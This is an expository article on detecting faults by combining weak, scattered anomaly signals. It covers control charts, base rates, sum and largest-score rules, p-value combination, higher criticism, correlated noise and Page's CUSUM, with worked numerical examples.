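# Combining weak, scattered anomaly signals when monitoring complex systems

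## What are weak, scattered signals, and why does no single alarm catch them?

Monitoring means continuously checking a working system for signs that something has gone wrong. People or programs monitor power stations, hospital wards, fleets of computers and deployed AI systems. Their most common tool is an alarm on one measurement, such as a light that comes on when a temperature passes a limit. This works for a fault with one large effect, but plenty of faults have many small effects in different places and at different times, each within the range that a healthy system produces. An alarm sensitive enough to catch one of these effects would also go off constantly in a healthy system. The alternative is to judge the small effects together, using methods that range from formal statistics to an experienced operator's judgment.

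### From fault to symptom to sensor

When a house's supply pipe cracks under the garden, nobody can see the crack. Over the following months, the water bill is a few percent higher than last year's, the shower gets slightly weaker, a cupboard by the outer wall smells faintly of damp, and a neighbour notices that one strip of lawn stays green through a dry August. But guests in July could explain the bill, neighbours watering their gardens in the evening could explain the weak shower, and old cupboards often smell, and nobody would dig up a garden over any one of the four signs.

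The crack is the fault. The higher bill, the weaker shower, the damp and the green strip are its symptoms, and the water meter, the residents and the neighbour act as sensors. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) that goes back to a 1997 article by Isermann and Ballé, defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from its acceptable or usual condition, and a symptom as a change in an observable quantity from normal behaviour. It reserves the word "failure" for a permanent loss of some required function, so the cracked pipe has not failed while it still delivers water. Monitoring is most useful after a fault appears and before the system fails.

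Detection can fail at any step. A new crack may leak too little to cause symptoms. A symptom may have no sensor, for example if it appears on a side of the lawn that nobody checks. Or the sensor may report too rarely. A meter that the water company reads twice a year cannot show which week the leak began.

A weak signal is a symptom too small compared with normal variation to justify an alarm on its own. A loss of 20 litres of water a day is a weak signal in a house whose use varies by 60 litres from one day to the next, but an obvious one in an empty house. Scattered signals are weak signals of the same fault spread over different sensors, machines, times or observers.

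Writers on management use "weak signal" a little differently. *Weak Signals Approach to ANSP Safety Performance*, a project on the safety of air navigation service providers, adopted Schoemaker and Day's 2009 definition of a weak signal as a piece of information that looks like background noise until someone connects it with other information or views it through a different frame. This covers rumours and hunches as well as measurements, but it is hard to use for monitoring because one can apply it with confidence only after finding the pattern. The statistical definition requires only the size of the deviation and the normal spread, which are both available beforehand.

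*Anomaly detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of methods for finding data that do not fit expected behaviour, calls observations a collective anomaly when they are abnormal together, even if each is normal alone. Scattered signals of a fault are collective anomalies whose observations also share a cause. The survey also describes contextual anomalies, such as a temperature of 35°F in summer, which would be ordinary in winter. "Normal" is therefore seldom one fixed range, and a deviation can look weak merely because someone compared it with the wrong season.

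### Four directions in which signals combine

The leaking pipe has symptoms that one could put together in four ways:

- Over time. One high water bill means little. Six in a row, each slightly above the same bill of the year before, mean more.
- Across components. A single weak tap probably needs cleaning, whereas slightly low flow at every tap in the house points to something upstream of them all.
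- Across kinds of measurement. The bill, the smell and the lawn have no common unit, so nobody can simply average them. People do combine such things, as a nurse did who recognised sepsis in a newborn from its colour, its temperature and a small wound that kept bleeding.
- Across observers. The residents know about the bill and the neighbour knows about the lawn. *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems* counts it among the strengths of a team that it can attend to a wider range of cues than any of its members can. The cues still have to reach one place.

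The National Academy of Engineering's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (2004) describes how analysts overlaid maps of debris hits from 33 space shuttle flights and found a pattern of damage under the right wing. A fuel line runs along the right side of the external tank, and small pieces of the tank's foam insulation had come loose where the line was attached. Some clustering would appear by chance in any set of 33 maps, so the overlay alone is suggestive at best, but the fuel line's position on the same side makes chance an unlikely explanation.

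In the shuttle case, the analysts learned from the pattern that something was wrong, and then from the fuel line what it was. IFAC's glossary calls the first step fault detection, which means establishing that a fault is present, and when. Fault diagnosis follows, and determines the kind, location and size of the fault. The distinction matters for combining signals because a method can be good at one and useless at the other. Measuring the total flow into the house at night, when every tap is shut, is an excellent way to detect a leak, but it gives no information about where to dig. Sometimes detection is enough, because anyone can close the main valve, but sometimes the fault still has to be diagnosed.

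### One sensor and one threshold

An anomaly score is a number for how far an observation departs from what is normal. For a single sensor the usual score is the distance from the normal mean, counted in standard deviations, where the standard deviation is the typical size of the sensor's ordinary scatter:

z = (reading − normal mean) / standard deviation

An alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that set it off, and the detection rate is the share of faulty cases that do. In the example below, each case is one reading.

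Suppose that readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), that a fault raises their mean by half a standard deviation, and that an alarm goes off when a reading is more than 3 standard deviations above the healthy mean. According to the areas in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's table *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*, a healthy reading has a 0.13% chance of setting off the alarm. A reading after the fault has a 0.62% chance, because it only has to be 2.5 standard deviations above the new mean. More than 99% of readings from the faulty system therefore raise no alarm. Lowering the threshold to 1 standard deviation increases the detection rate to 31%, but 16% of healthy readings then raise the alarm too.

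| Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Average healthy readings per false alarm | Average faulty readings per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 741 | 161 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 44 | 15 |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 6.3 | 3.2 |

No threshold we could add to this table would work well, because the fault shifts the mean by only half a standard deviation, so the bell curves for healthy and faulty readings mostly overlap. Even a threshold halfway between the two means, at 0.25, misclassifies 40% of healthy readings and 40% of faulty ones. If the fault shifted the mean by 5 standard deviations instead, a threshold of 3 would detect 97.7% of faulty readings at the same false alarm rate of 0.13%.

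The alarm at 3 does become more frequent when the system is faulty. If the sensor takes a reading every minute, an operator gets about two false alarms a day from the healthy system and about nine alarms a day from the faulty one. The operator would surely notice the difference if the readings are independent of one another, but only by counting alarms over a whole day. Each alarm by itself looks exactly like the false ones, so the operator is already detecting the fault by combining signals over time.

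Industrial quality control has faced this trade-off since Walter Shewhart proposed the control chart in the 1920s. The chart plots successive measurements with a limit line on either side of the mean. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a chapter of the institute's statistics handbook, puts the customary limits at 3 standard deviations from the mean. A healthy process then crosses a limit by chance about once in 371 points. The handbook says the choice of 3 is arbitrary and depends on how much risk of a needless search management will accept. It also says that a process with every point inside the limits may still have something wrong with it. For example, a run of 25 points above the centre line followed by five below it would need explaining, even if none of them set off an alarm.

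For this reason many charts add extra rules, such as an alarm after eight consecutive points on one side of the centre line. This rule helps detect small shifts. In a healthy process, the probability of eight readings in a row above the mean is 0.5⁸, or 0.39%. After an upward shift of half a standard deviation, each reading has a 69% chance of landing above the old mean, so the probability of eight in a row is 5.2%, thirteen times as high. The same shift raises the probability of the single alarm at 3 standard deviations by a factor of less than five. But the extra rules also add false alarms. According to NIST, the full set raises the false alarm rate from one in 371 points to about one in 92.

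These rates also assume that the process's normal behavior is known. When the measurement is a count of rare events averaging 0.8, a healthy process has a 0.9% chance of exceeding the upper limit, several times the nominal value, because such counts do not follow a bell curve. Limits computed from little data may perform quite differently from textbook limits. Shewhart's rule of thumb was to collect at least 25 samples of four measurements each, under the same conditions, before concluding that a process was stable.

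### How many of the alarms are real?

So far the question has been how often a faulty system raises an alarm. The person who answers the alarm has the reverse question: given that it went off, how likely is a fault? This is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, and it depends on the base rate, which is how common the fault is among all cases checked. Write b for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate. Real alarms make up a share b × D of all cases and false alarms a share (1 − b) × F, so

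positive predictive value = b × D / (b × D + (1 − b) × F)

Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real. Suppose 100 cases in 1,000,000 are bad, and a monitor detects 90% of the bad cases but also flags 1% of the good ones. It flags 90 bad cases and 9,999 good ones, so only 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms are real. An investigator would have to check about 112 alarms for each real fault.

When faults are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, F. Raising the detection rate to 100% gives 100 real alarms among 10,099, which is still only 1%. Cutting F to 0.01% instead leaves 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half are real.

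*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about programs that watch computers for break-ins. The fallacy is ignoring the base rate when estimating a probability by intuition. Most people would be alarmed to test positive on a 99% accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, but their chance of being ill would be only about 1%. Axelsson imagines a small site with a few dozen users, 1,000,000 log records a day and two break-ins a day that leave ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 come from break-ins. If the program detects every one of these records and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it detects only 70% of them, the share is still 58%. But with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection.

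Axelsson's inputs were assumptions that he called subjective, but the result does not depend on them, since the problem also appears at much higher base rates. In an example from *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, 1% of network traffic consists of attacks and the detector is right 90% of the time, yet about 92% of its alarms are false. Axelsson believed, but had not tested, that a security officer facing mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm, including the real ones.

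The same arithmetic shows why combining signals helps. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a fault after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by D/F. This factor is 90 for the monitor with D = 90% and F = 1%. For the single sensor with its threshold at 3, it is 0.62/0.135, or 4.6, so if one system in 10,000 has the fault, about one alarm in 2,200 is real. When several sensors err independently of one another, their factors multiply. Two simultaneous alarms multiply the odds by 21, and six multiply them by about 9,500, which brings a one-in-10,000 fault to nearly even odds.

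Waiting for six alarms still almost never works, because with a detection rate of 0.62% they coincide less than once in ten trillion readings. Nearly all the evidence of the fault is in readings below the threshold, which separate alarms on each sensor ignore. A monitor that adds up the scores before applying one threshold to the total uses those readings, and with a hundred such sensors it can easily detect the half-deviation shift.

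## How much is gained by combining many weak signals at one moment?

To combine a hundred sensors like those in the last example, a monitor takes one reading from each at the same moment and adds up their scores. (Adding up successive readings follows similar rules but makes the operator wait, and the next section covers it.)

If a fault raises every score by δ, it raises the total of n scores by nδ. The noise in the total grows more slowly. When the streams err independently their variances add up, so the total has a variance of n and a standard deviation of √n. In units of its own standard deviation, the total therefore moves by

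nδ / √n = √n × δ

If 100 independent streams each shift by 0.5 standard deviations, their total shifts by 5 of its own standard deviations. A threshold of 3 standard deviations on the total has the same 0.13% false alarm rate as a threshold of 3 on one stream, but its detection rate is 97.7%.

The gain grows only with the square root of the number of streams, so a monitor needs four times as many streams to detect a shift half as large. The formula also assumes that the fault reaches every stream. If it reaches only k of them, the total moves by kδ/√n, and every healthy stream adds only noise.

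### The sum against the largest score

A fault is dense if it shifts many streams slightly and sparse if it shifts a few streams more strongly. For a sparse fault, the obvious alternative to summing the scores is to raise an alarm when the largest single score crosses a threshold. That threshold has to be higher than 3, because any one of a hundred healthy streams could cross it by chance. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 0.13%, the rate for each stream can be only about 0.00135%, which requires a threshold of 4.20.

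| Rule, at an overall false alarm rate of 0.13% | All 100 streams shift by 0.5 | 3 of 100 streams shift by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 98% | 4% |
| Sum of the squared scores | 10% | 49% |
| Largest score | 1% | 81% |

In the sparse case, the three shifted streams move the total by 3 × 4 / 10 = 1.2 standard deviations, well short of 3. But each has a 42% chance of exceeding 4.20, so the chance that at least one does is 81%. In the dense case, each stream has only a 0.011% chance of exceeding 4.20, so the chance that at least one of the hundred does is about 1%.

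Squared scores are meant for an operator who does not know which way a fault will push the streams. If half the streams rise and half fall, the plain sum cancels out, but the sum of squares still grows. In the dense case, however, squaring the scores lowers detection from 98% to 10%.

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, worked out when each rule is best if the direction of the shift is unknown. The sum of squares is close to optimal if the fault affects more than about √n streams, and the largest score is optimal if it affects fewer than about n^(1/4). With a million streams, those limits are 1,000 and 32. To detect a fault in a single stream, the sum of squares needs a shift on the order of n^(1/4), or about 32 standard deviations, while the largest score needs only about √(2 ln n), or 5.3. Between the two limits neither rule is optimal, and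 sometimes neither can detect a fault that another method could.

### Combining p-values

Streams often use different units, and many do not follow a bell curve. Converting each reading to a p-value puts them on the same scale. A p-value is the probability that a healthy stream would produce a reading at least as extreme as the one observed, so in a healthy system it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An operator can calculate it from past records without assuming the readings follow a particular distribution. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) describes how Neill and Lingwall did this for disease surveillance. If d of the T past case counts for a district were higher than today's count, today's p-value is (d + 1)/(T + 1).

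Four common rules turn n p-values into one:

- Fisher's rule adds up −2 ln p over all streams. In a healthy system with independent streams, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom.
- Stouffer's rule converts each p-value back into a bell-curve score, adds the scores and divides by √n. If the streams follow bell curves to begin with, this is the plain sum again.
- Tippett's rule takes the smallest p-value and corrects it for the number of chances, which is the same as using the largest score.
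- The Cauchy rule, from Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, computes T, the average of tan((0.5 − p)π) over all streams. The combined p-value is then 1/2 − arctan(T)/π.

Two small examples show how much the choice matters. In the first, four sensors each give a p-value of 0.05. In the second, one sensor gives 0.001 and the other three give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7.

| Rule | Four p-values of 0.05 | 0.001, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 |
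|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 0.0005 | 0.044 |
| Fisher | 0.0023 | 0.014 |
| Cauchy | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Tippett | 0.19 | 0.004 |

The order reverses. Stouffer's rule is most sensitive to agreement among weak results, and Tippett's to one strong result. Fisher's is a reasonable compromise at this scale. In the hundred-stream examples, it would detect the dense fault about 94% of the time and the sparse one just under 40% of the time.

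The Cauchy rule combines four p-values of 0.05 into 0.05, the same as for one sensor. This is correct if the four sensors are copies of one another, although it looks wasteful. This behavior makes the rule useful when streams share noise.

Some methods need only a ranking of cases, not p-values. Olsson and Holst (2015), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Aggregating Anomalies for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, use a ranking from any anomaly score to test whether a group of cases is anomalous as a whole. They applied the method to industrial crane movements and to fuel consumption.

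### Higher criticism

In 1976 the statistician John Tukey told his students about a young psychologist who had run 250 tests and was proud that 11 of them were significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's remedy was a test of the whole collection of tests, which he called higher criticism after a school of Biblical scholarship. It compares the share of p-values below some level α with the share that a healthy system would produce, which is α itself:

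HC(α) = √n × (share of p-values below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

For the psychologist's results this is about −0.4, where Tukey would have wanted at least 2.

Tukey used only the 5% level. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) computes HC(α) at every level up to some limit, often 1/2, and takes the largest value. In practice, a program sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 1/n, the second smallest with 2/n, and so on.

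This helps because the excess of small p-values is easiest to see at a level that depends on the fault. Suppose a fault shifts 1,000 of a million streams by 2.04 standard deviations, the case that Donoho and Jin simulated. The sum of all scores also moves by only 2.04 of its own standard deviations, so an alarm on the sum detects the fault 17% of the time at the usual false alarm rate of 0.13%. An alarm on the largest score needs a threshold of 5.95 to have the same false alarm rate, and it detects the fault about 5% of the time. Counting the streams that score above 4.08 works better. A healthy system has about 22 or 23 of them, and the fault adds about 21. An alarm at 39 or more such streams has a false alarm rate of 0.10% and detects the fault about 76% of the time.

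The cutoff of 4.08 is twice the size of the shift. It gives clearer evidence than a cutoff of 2.04, where the affected streams are most common, because about 20,700 healthy streams also score above 2.04. The 500 affected streams above 2.04 amount to 3.5 standard deviations of the healthy count, compared with 4.4 at the higher cutoff. Donoho and Jin proved that the best cutoff for weak faults is twice the shift.

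An operator who knew the shift could count the signals that pass the best cutoff. Higher criticism (HC) has to try all the cutoffs to find the best one, so it needs a higher threshold for the same false alarm rate. In simulations in Donoho and Jin's 2015 review, HC had to exceed about 4 for a false alarm rate of 1% and about 5 for 0.1%, whereas a single normally distributed score would have to exceed 2.3 and 3.1. These thresholds apply to a version of HC that ignores p-values below 1/n. Without that exclusion, one tiny p-value in a healthy system can inflate HC so much that the threshold for 0.1% exceeds 30.

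According to *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025), trimming the range further does little harm if it removes the larger levels, but removing too many of the smallest ones leaves the test unable to detect very sparse faults. The few affected streams are then too few to stand out among the many healthy ones below each remaining level.

### The detection boundary

How weak can a sparse fault be before no method can detect it? Donoho and Jin describe the fault by two numbers. The sparsity β, between 1/2 and 1, means that the fault affects a share n^(−β) of the streams. The strength r means that it shifts each of them by √(2r ln n) standard deviations. The mathematician Yuri Ingster had already found the smallest detectable strength:

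r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Above this boundary, the best test makes almost no errors once n is large enough, while below it no test does essentially better than guessing. The best test is the likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the data are with and without the fault, but using it requires knowing β and r in advance. Higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary and doesn't require either value.

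The second formula gives the boundary for the largest-score rule over the whole range, so that rule needs a stronger fault whenever β is below 3/4. Fisher's rule fails for every β above 1/2 as n grows, even for shifts as large as √(2 ln n), because it adds up all the streams, and the few affected ones change the total by less than its random variation.

With a million streams, the boundary corresponds to the following shifts:

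| Affected streams | β | Smallest detectable shift, any method | Smallest detectable shift, largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

These numbers describe the limit as n grows, and in a real system a fault may have to be considerably stronger to be detected. Donoho and Jin calculated an example with β = 0.5 and r = 0.05, which is on the detectable side. Even with ten billion streams, the expected excess at the best cutoff was 2.29 standard deviations, below the typical maximum over all cutoffs in a healthy system, which is about 2.50. They left open whether the theory describes practice in small samples. An operator with a hundred sensors should simulate the competing rules before choosing one.

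### Detecting a fault without finding the affected streams

In the million-stream example, about 43 streams score above 4.08, and roughly half of them are healthy. That count is good evidence of a fault, but an engineer who inspected all 43 streams would waste about half the visits. The other 979 affected streams score lower, where healthy streams far outnumber them. A fault can therefore be detected from the number of high scores even when most of the affected streams can't be identified from their individual scores.

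Later theory separates detecting that a fault exists from identifying which streams it affects. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) distinguishes four regions as faults get stronger. Faults are first undetectable, then detectable, then strong enough for thresholding to identify some of the affected streams, and finally strong enough for it to identify almost all of them. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) similarly places the boundary for detecting that any signal exists below those for discovering some of the signals and for telling signals from noise across all streams.

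Finding every affected stream without any mistakes is harder still. The highest of a million healthy scores is typically about 4.9, and the lowest of 1,000 affected scores is typically about 3.2 below their mean. For the two groups to separate completely, the shift would have to exceed about 8 standard deviations, four times the shift in the example. Gao and Stoev (2018), in *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, proved that there is a sharp limit of this kind, below which no threshold, even one chosen from the data, can recover the affected set perfectly.

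Combining weak signals can detect an effect without identifying its source, as in a genetic study of Crohn's disease. Liu and Xie analysed 293,426 variants in 997 people, about half of whom had the disease. Two variants stood out individually. After removing both, Liu and Xie combined the remaining 293,424 p-values with the Cauchy rule and got 0.030. This suggests that some of those variants are also associated with the disease, but does not show which ones. The evidence is modest, since a p-value this low would occur by chance in about one in 33 data sets with no real associations.

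The same boundary applies to some diagnosis problems. *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026) considers sorting cases into several classes when few of the measured features are useful and each of those is weak. If the number of classes is fixed, or grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of features, Ingster's formula gives the strength the useful features need. With more classes, they have to be stronger.

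### When the streams share noise

All the calculations so far assume that streams err independently, which is rarely true of sensors in one system. The taps in a house share the mains pressure, and servers in one hall share a cooling system. Kotekal and Gao (2021), in *Minimax rates for sparse signal detection under correlation*, use a simple model of this. Each score is the fault's shift plus a part of the noise common to all streams and a part of its own:

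score = shift + √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × Z

All streams share the same W, but each has its own Z, and any two streams have a correlation of ρ. When n streams with variance 1 are added, the Z terms partly cancel but the W terms do not, so the variance of the sum is n + n(n − 1)ρ. For 100 streams with a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum is about 33, compared with 10 if the streams were uncorrelated.

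The dense fault still raises the total by 50, but that is now only 1.5 standard deviations instead of 5. If the operator resets the threshold to keep the false alarm rate at 0.13%, the detection rate falls from 98% to 7%. If nobody notices the correlation and the threshold stays the same, the false alarm rate rises to 18%.

Adding more streams barely helps. As n grows, the shift of the total approaches δ/√ρ, which is 1.58 standard deviations here, only slightly more than a hundred streams give. The hundred correlated streams produce the same shift as about nine independent ones, and no number of them can produce a larger shift than ten independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the shift from 5 standard deviations to 3.5.

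An operator should at least measure how much the total varies in healthy operation instead of assuming that the variation grows as √n. This corrects the false alarm rate but doesn't restore the lost detection rate. Restoring it requires removing the shared noise or making use of it.

### Removing or modelling the shared noise

The simplest remedy is to subtract the average of all streams from each one, which removes W. In the sparse example with a correlation of 0.1, this lowers each affected stream's shift from 4 to 3.88, because the fault has raised the average a little. But the standard deviation of the noise also falls, to 0.94, so the shift is now 4.1 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5 it would be 5.5, so shared noise makes the sparse fault easier to detect once the average is subtracted.

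Subtracting the average does not work for the dense fault, because the fault shifts every stream equally and is removed along with the noise. A monitor can only tell the two apart by using a reference that the noise affects and the fault does not. For sensors that all drift with the weather, this might be the outdoor temperature. For a fault caused by a software update, it might be a group of machines that did not receive the update. Reducing noise at the source can also help more than adding streams, and the section on automated telemetry describes how Meta does this.

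This explains an apparent conflict in the theory. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, found that independent noise is the hardest case, so correlation can only help. Kotekal and Gao found that strong correlation makes detection easier, moderate correlation makes it harder and weak correlation makes no difference. But Hall and Jin studied faults that affect fewer than √n streams, which leave plenty of healthy streams as a reference. In Kotekal and Gao's results, moderate correlation doesn't hinder the detection of such faults either, but it does hinder the detection of faults that affect nearly every stream.

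Kotekal and Gao call a correlation "weak" if it is at most on the order of 1/√n, or 0.1 for a hundred streams. The same correlation reduced the shift in the plain sum from 5 standard deviations to 1.5. The two results are compatible because Kotekal and Gao consider faults that may push streams in either direction, in an unknown pattern. A detector for such faults has to use something like the squared scores, which detected the dense fault only 10% of the time even with independent noise. The plain sum does much better because it uses the shifts' common direction, but it quickly loses that advantage when the streams also share noise in that direction.

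When correlation is more complicated than one common part, the monitor can model it. Hall and Jin multiply the scores by a matrix computed from the correlations, which makes the noise independent and the shifts larger, and then apply a form of higher criticism. For their main results, they assume that the correlation matrix is known and that correlation fades with the distance between streams. A hundred streams have 4,950 pairwise correlations, which an operator would have to estimate from healthy data and update whenever the system changes. Errors in the estimates carry over into the transformed scores.

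### Rules that tolerate dependence

The Cauchy rule doesn't require estimating correlations. The combined p-value is exactly right if the p-values are independent. It is also exactly right if they are all identical, because their average transformed value is then the same as any single one. Between these extremes, Liu and Xie proved that the rule is accurate for very small p-values if every pair of underlying scores follows a two-dimensional bell curve. *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2021) relaxed this condition and showed that six popular models of dependence satisfy the weaker one.

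In Liu and Xie's simulations, 20 to 60 streams had correlations between 0 and 0.4, and a fault affected 5% to 20% of them. Higher criticism lost much of its power as the correlation rose. The Cauchy rule performed well in every setting, though the Berk-Jones test, a relative of higher criticism, was better when the fault affected a larger share of the streams and the correlation was weak. The Cauchy rule was also much faster, screening 15,279 genes in about 10 seconds. The other three tests together needed nearly 12 days because they had to reshuffle the data many times to account for correlation.

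The Cauchy rule tolerates dependence but doesn't correct for it. The largest transformed values dominate the average, so the rule behaves much like Tippett's and misses most dense faults. It also turns a p-value near 1 into a large negative number, so a sensor with a p-value of 0.999 exactly cancels one with 0.001, even though the second may have detected a real fault. *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025) includes among its examples a truncated Cauchy rule, which prevents this cancellation by cutting off the negative half.

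Yang and Xue (2026) show in *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* that Cauchy-type rules need p-values with a small relative error far out in the tail. An absolute error of 0.001 matters little for a p-value of 0.2, but it is 100 times the size of a p-value of 0.00001. In one of their examples, the rule fails even though the streams are independent, because the scores have much heavier tails than the bell curve used to compute the p-values.

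The largest score has the same weakness. Suppose the chance that a healthy score exceeds x is 1/x⁴, for x above 1. A score above 4.20 then occurs in 0.32% of healthy readings, about 240 times as often as under a bell curve, and an alarm on the largest of a hundred scores goes off in about 27% of healthy checks instead of 0.13%. Past records can replace the bell curve only if they are long enough. With 1,000 healthy readings, the smallest p-value the ranking method can produce is about 0.1%. To reach the 0.00135% needed for each of a hundred streams, an operator would need about 74,000 healthy readings per stream.

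## How does evidence of a small fault build up over time?

When a fault persists, a monitor can also add up successive readings from the same stream. The gain again grows with the square root of the number of readings added. But nobody knows in advance when a fault will begin, so it is unclear where to start adding. Waiting for more readings also gives the fault time to do damage. A good rule therefore has a short detection delay, which is the time between the start of the fault and the alarm, and a long average time between false alarms.

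### Page's cumulative sum

A running total of the scores z, kept from the day the monitor starts, gets noisier as readings accumulate. After 10,000 healthy readings, the total has a standard deviation of 100. A fault that shifts the average score by half of a single score's standard deviation would then need 200 more readings to move the total by 100.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, derives it from the running total in two steps. The first is to subtract a fixed reference value k from every score, so that the total drifts downwards while the system is healthy. The second is to reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative, which discards old evidence of good health. The update rule is

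new C = max(0, old C + z − k)

and the alarm goes off when C exceeds a limit h. After a fault that shifts the scores by δ, C rises by δ − k per reading on average. The best choice of k is half the shift that the operator most wants to detect.

Bourazas works through 20 simulated readings with k = 0.25 and h = 5.597. The fault begins at reading 11 and shifts the scores by 0.45.

| Reading | z | C |
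|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| 11 | 2.09 | 3.40 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 4.14 |
| 13 | 2.90 | 6.79 |

C passes the limit at reading 13, although no single reading reaches 3. The first reading after C was last at zero also gives an estimate of when the fault began. Here that is reading 8, three readings before the fault actually began.

The delay in this example is three readings, but with these settings it would usually be about 22. By chance, the ten readings after the change average 1.38, three times the actual shift.

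### CUSUM against a fixed limit

The statistical software company SAS publishes average waiting times for CUSUM charts. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, a chart for upward shifts gives false alarms almost exactly as often as a rule that triggers on any single reading above 3 standard deviations, so the two can be compared directly.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Average readings until a CUSUM alarm | Average readings until one exceeds 3 |
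|---|---|---|
| None | 737 | 741 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 336 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 161 |
| 1 | 11 | 44 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

With one reading a minute, the fixed limit takes more than two and a half hours to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, while the CUSUM takes half an hour. The fixed limit is faster for shifts of 3 standard deviations, because one reading is often enough to raise an alarm. Bourazas notes that operators often run both.

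The reference value doesn't have to be exact. This chart is tuned to a shift of 0.5 and takes 84 readings to detect a shift of 0.25. A chart with k = 0.125 and the same false alarm rate would take about 75.

Detecting both upward and downward shifts requires two charts, which halves the time between false alarms to 368 readings. An alarm does not prove that the mean has moved. In another of Bourazas's examples, doubling the standard deviation without changing the mean cut the average time to an alarm from 200 readings to about 15.

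### The shortest possible delay

CUSUM adds up the logarithms of likelihood ratios. Each reading multiplies the odds of a fault by the probability of that reading in a faulty system divided by its probability in a healthy one. If readings are normally distributed and a fault shifts their mean by δ, the logarithm of this ratio is δ × (z − δ/2), which is δ times the CUSUM increment with k = δ/2. In a faulty system the logarithm averages δ²/2 per reading. This average is the information per observation, I, and other distributions have different formulas for it.

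Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, found how short the delay can be. If the average time between false alarms has to be at least γ readings, then for large γ the shortest achievable delay is about

ln γ / I

and CUSUM achieves it. The logarithm arises because a healthy stream rarely produces a high likelihood ratio: the chance that the ratio, counted from a fixed start, ever reaches γ is at most 1/γ. A limit of about ln γ on the summed logarithms therefore keeps false alarms rare enough, and faulty readings contribute I each towards it.

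Lorden's result holds in the limit as γ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's CUSUM rule is exactly optimal. *Quickest Change Detection with a Censoring Sensor in the Minimax Setting* (2014) credits Ritov with the same result and states that it holds for any γ above 1. The exact result assumes independent readings and known distributions before and after the change. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of later theory, CUSUM also achieves Lorden's bound for dependent readings under certain regularity conditions, but only in the limit.

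"Delay" in these theorems means worst-case delay. No rule has the shortest delay for every starting time of the fault, so Lorden used the worst starting time and the least helpful readings before it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, calls this pessimistic and describes an alternative by Pollak that averages over the earlier readings. CUSUM is optimal in the limit under Pollak's criterion too.

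The formula predicts the delay poorly at ordinary false alarm rates. For γ = 737 and a shift of 0.5, it gives 6.6/0.125, or 53 readings, but the CUSUM chart takes 29. The formula omits terms that are negligible for very large γ but still large here. It is much better at predicting how much the delay grows when false alarms are made rarer. Making them ten times rarer should add ln 10/0.125, or about 18 readings, and the delay does rise from 29 to about 47. With a fixed limit on single readings, the same change raises the delay from 161 readings to nearly 1,200.

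### Many streams over time

Information adds up across independent streams. If a fault shifts 100 of them by 0.5 each, one reading from every stream provides 100 × 0.125 = 12.5 units of information, more than the 6.6 in the example above. This agrees with the earlier finding that one reading from each is usually enough. Detection is harder when the fault affects only a few streams and we don't know which ones or when it began.

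One can run a CUSUM on each stream and raise an alarm when any of them passes its threshold. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023) describes this rule as very simple but poor when the fault affects many streams. Yajun Mei proposed comparing the sum of all the CUSUMs with a single threshold. This rule doesn't require knowing which streams the fault affects, and *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) reports that it is asymptotically optimal for every possible subset of affected streams. But a healthy stream's CUSUM is often slightly above zero, and in a sum over a hundred streams, that noise can hide a fault that affects only a few.

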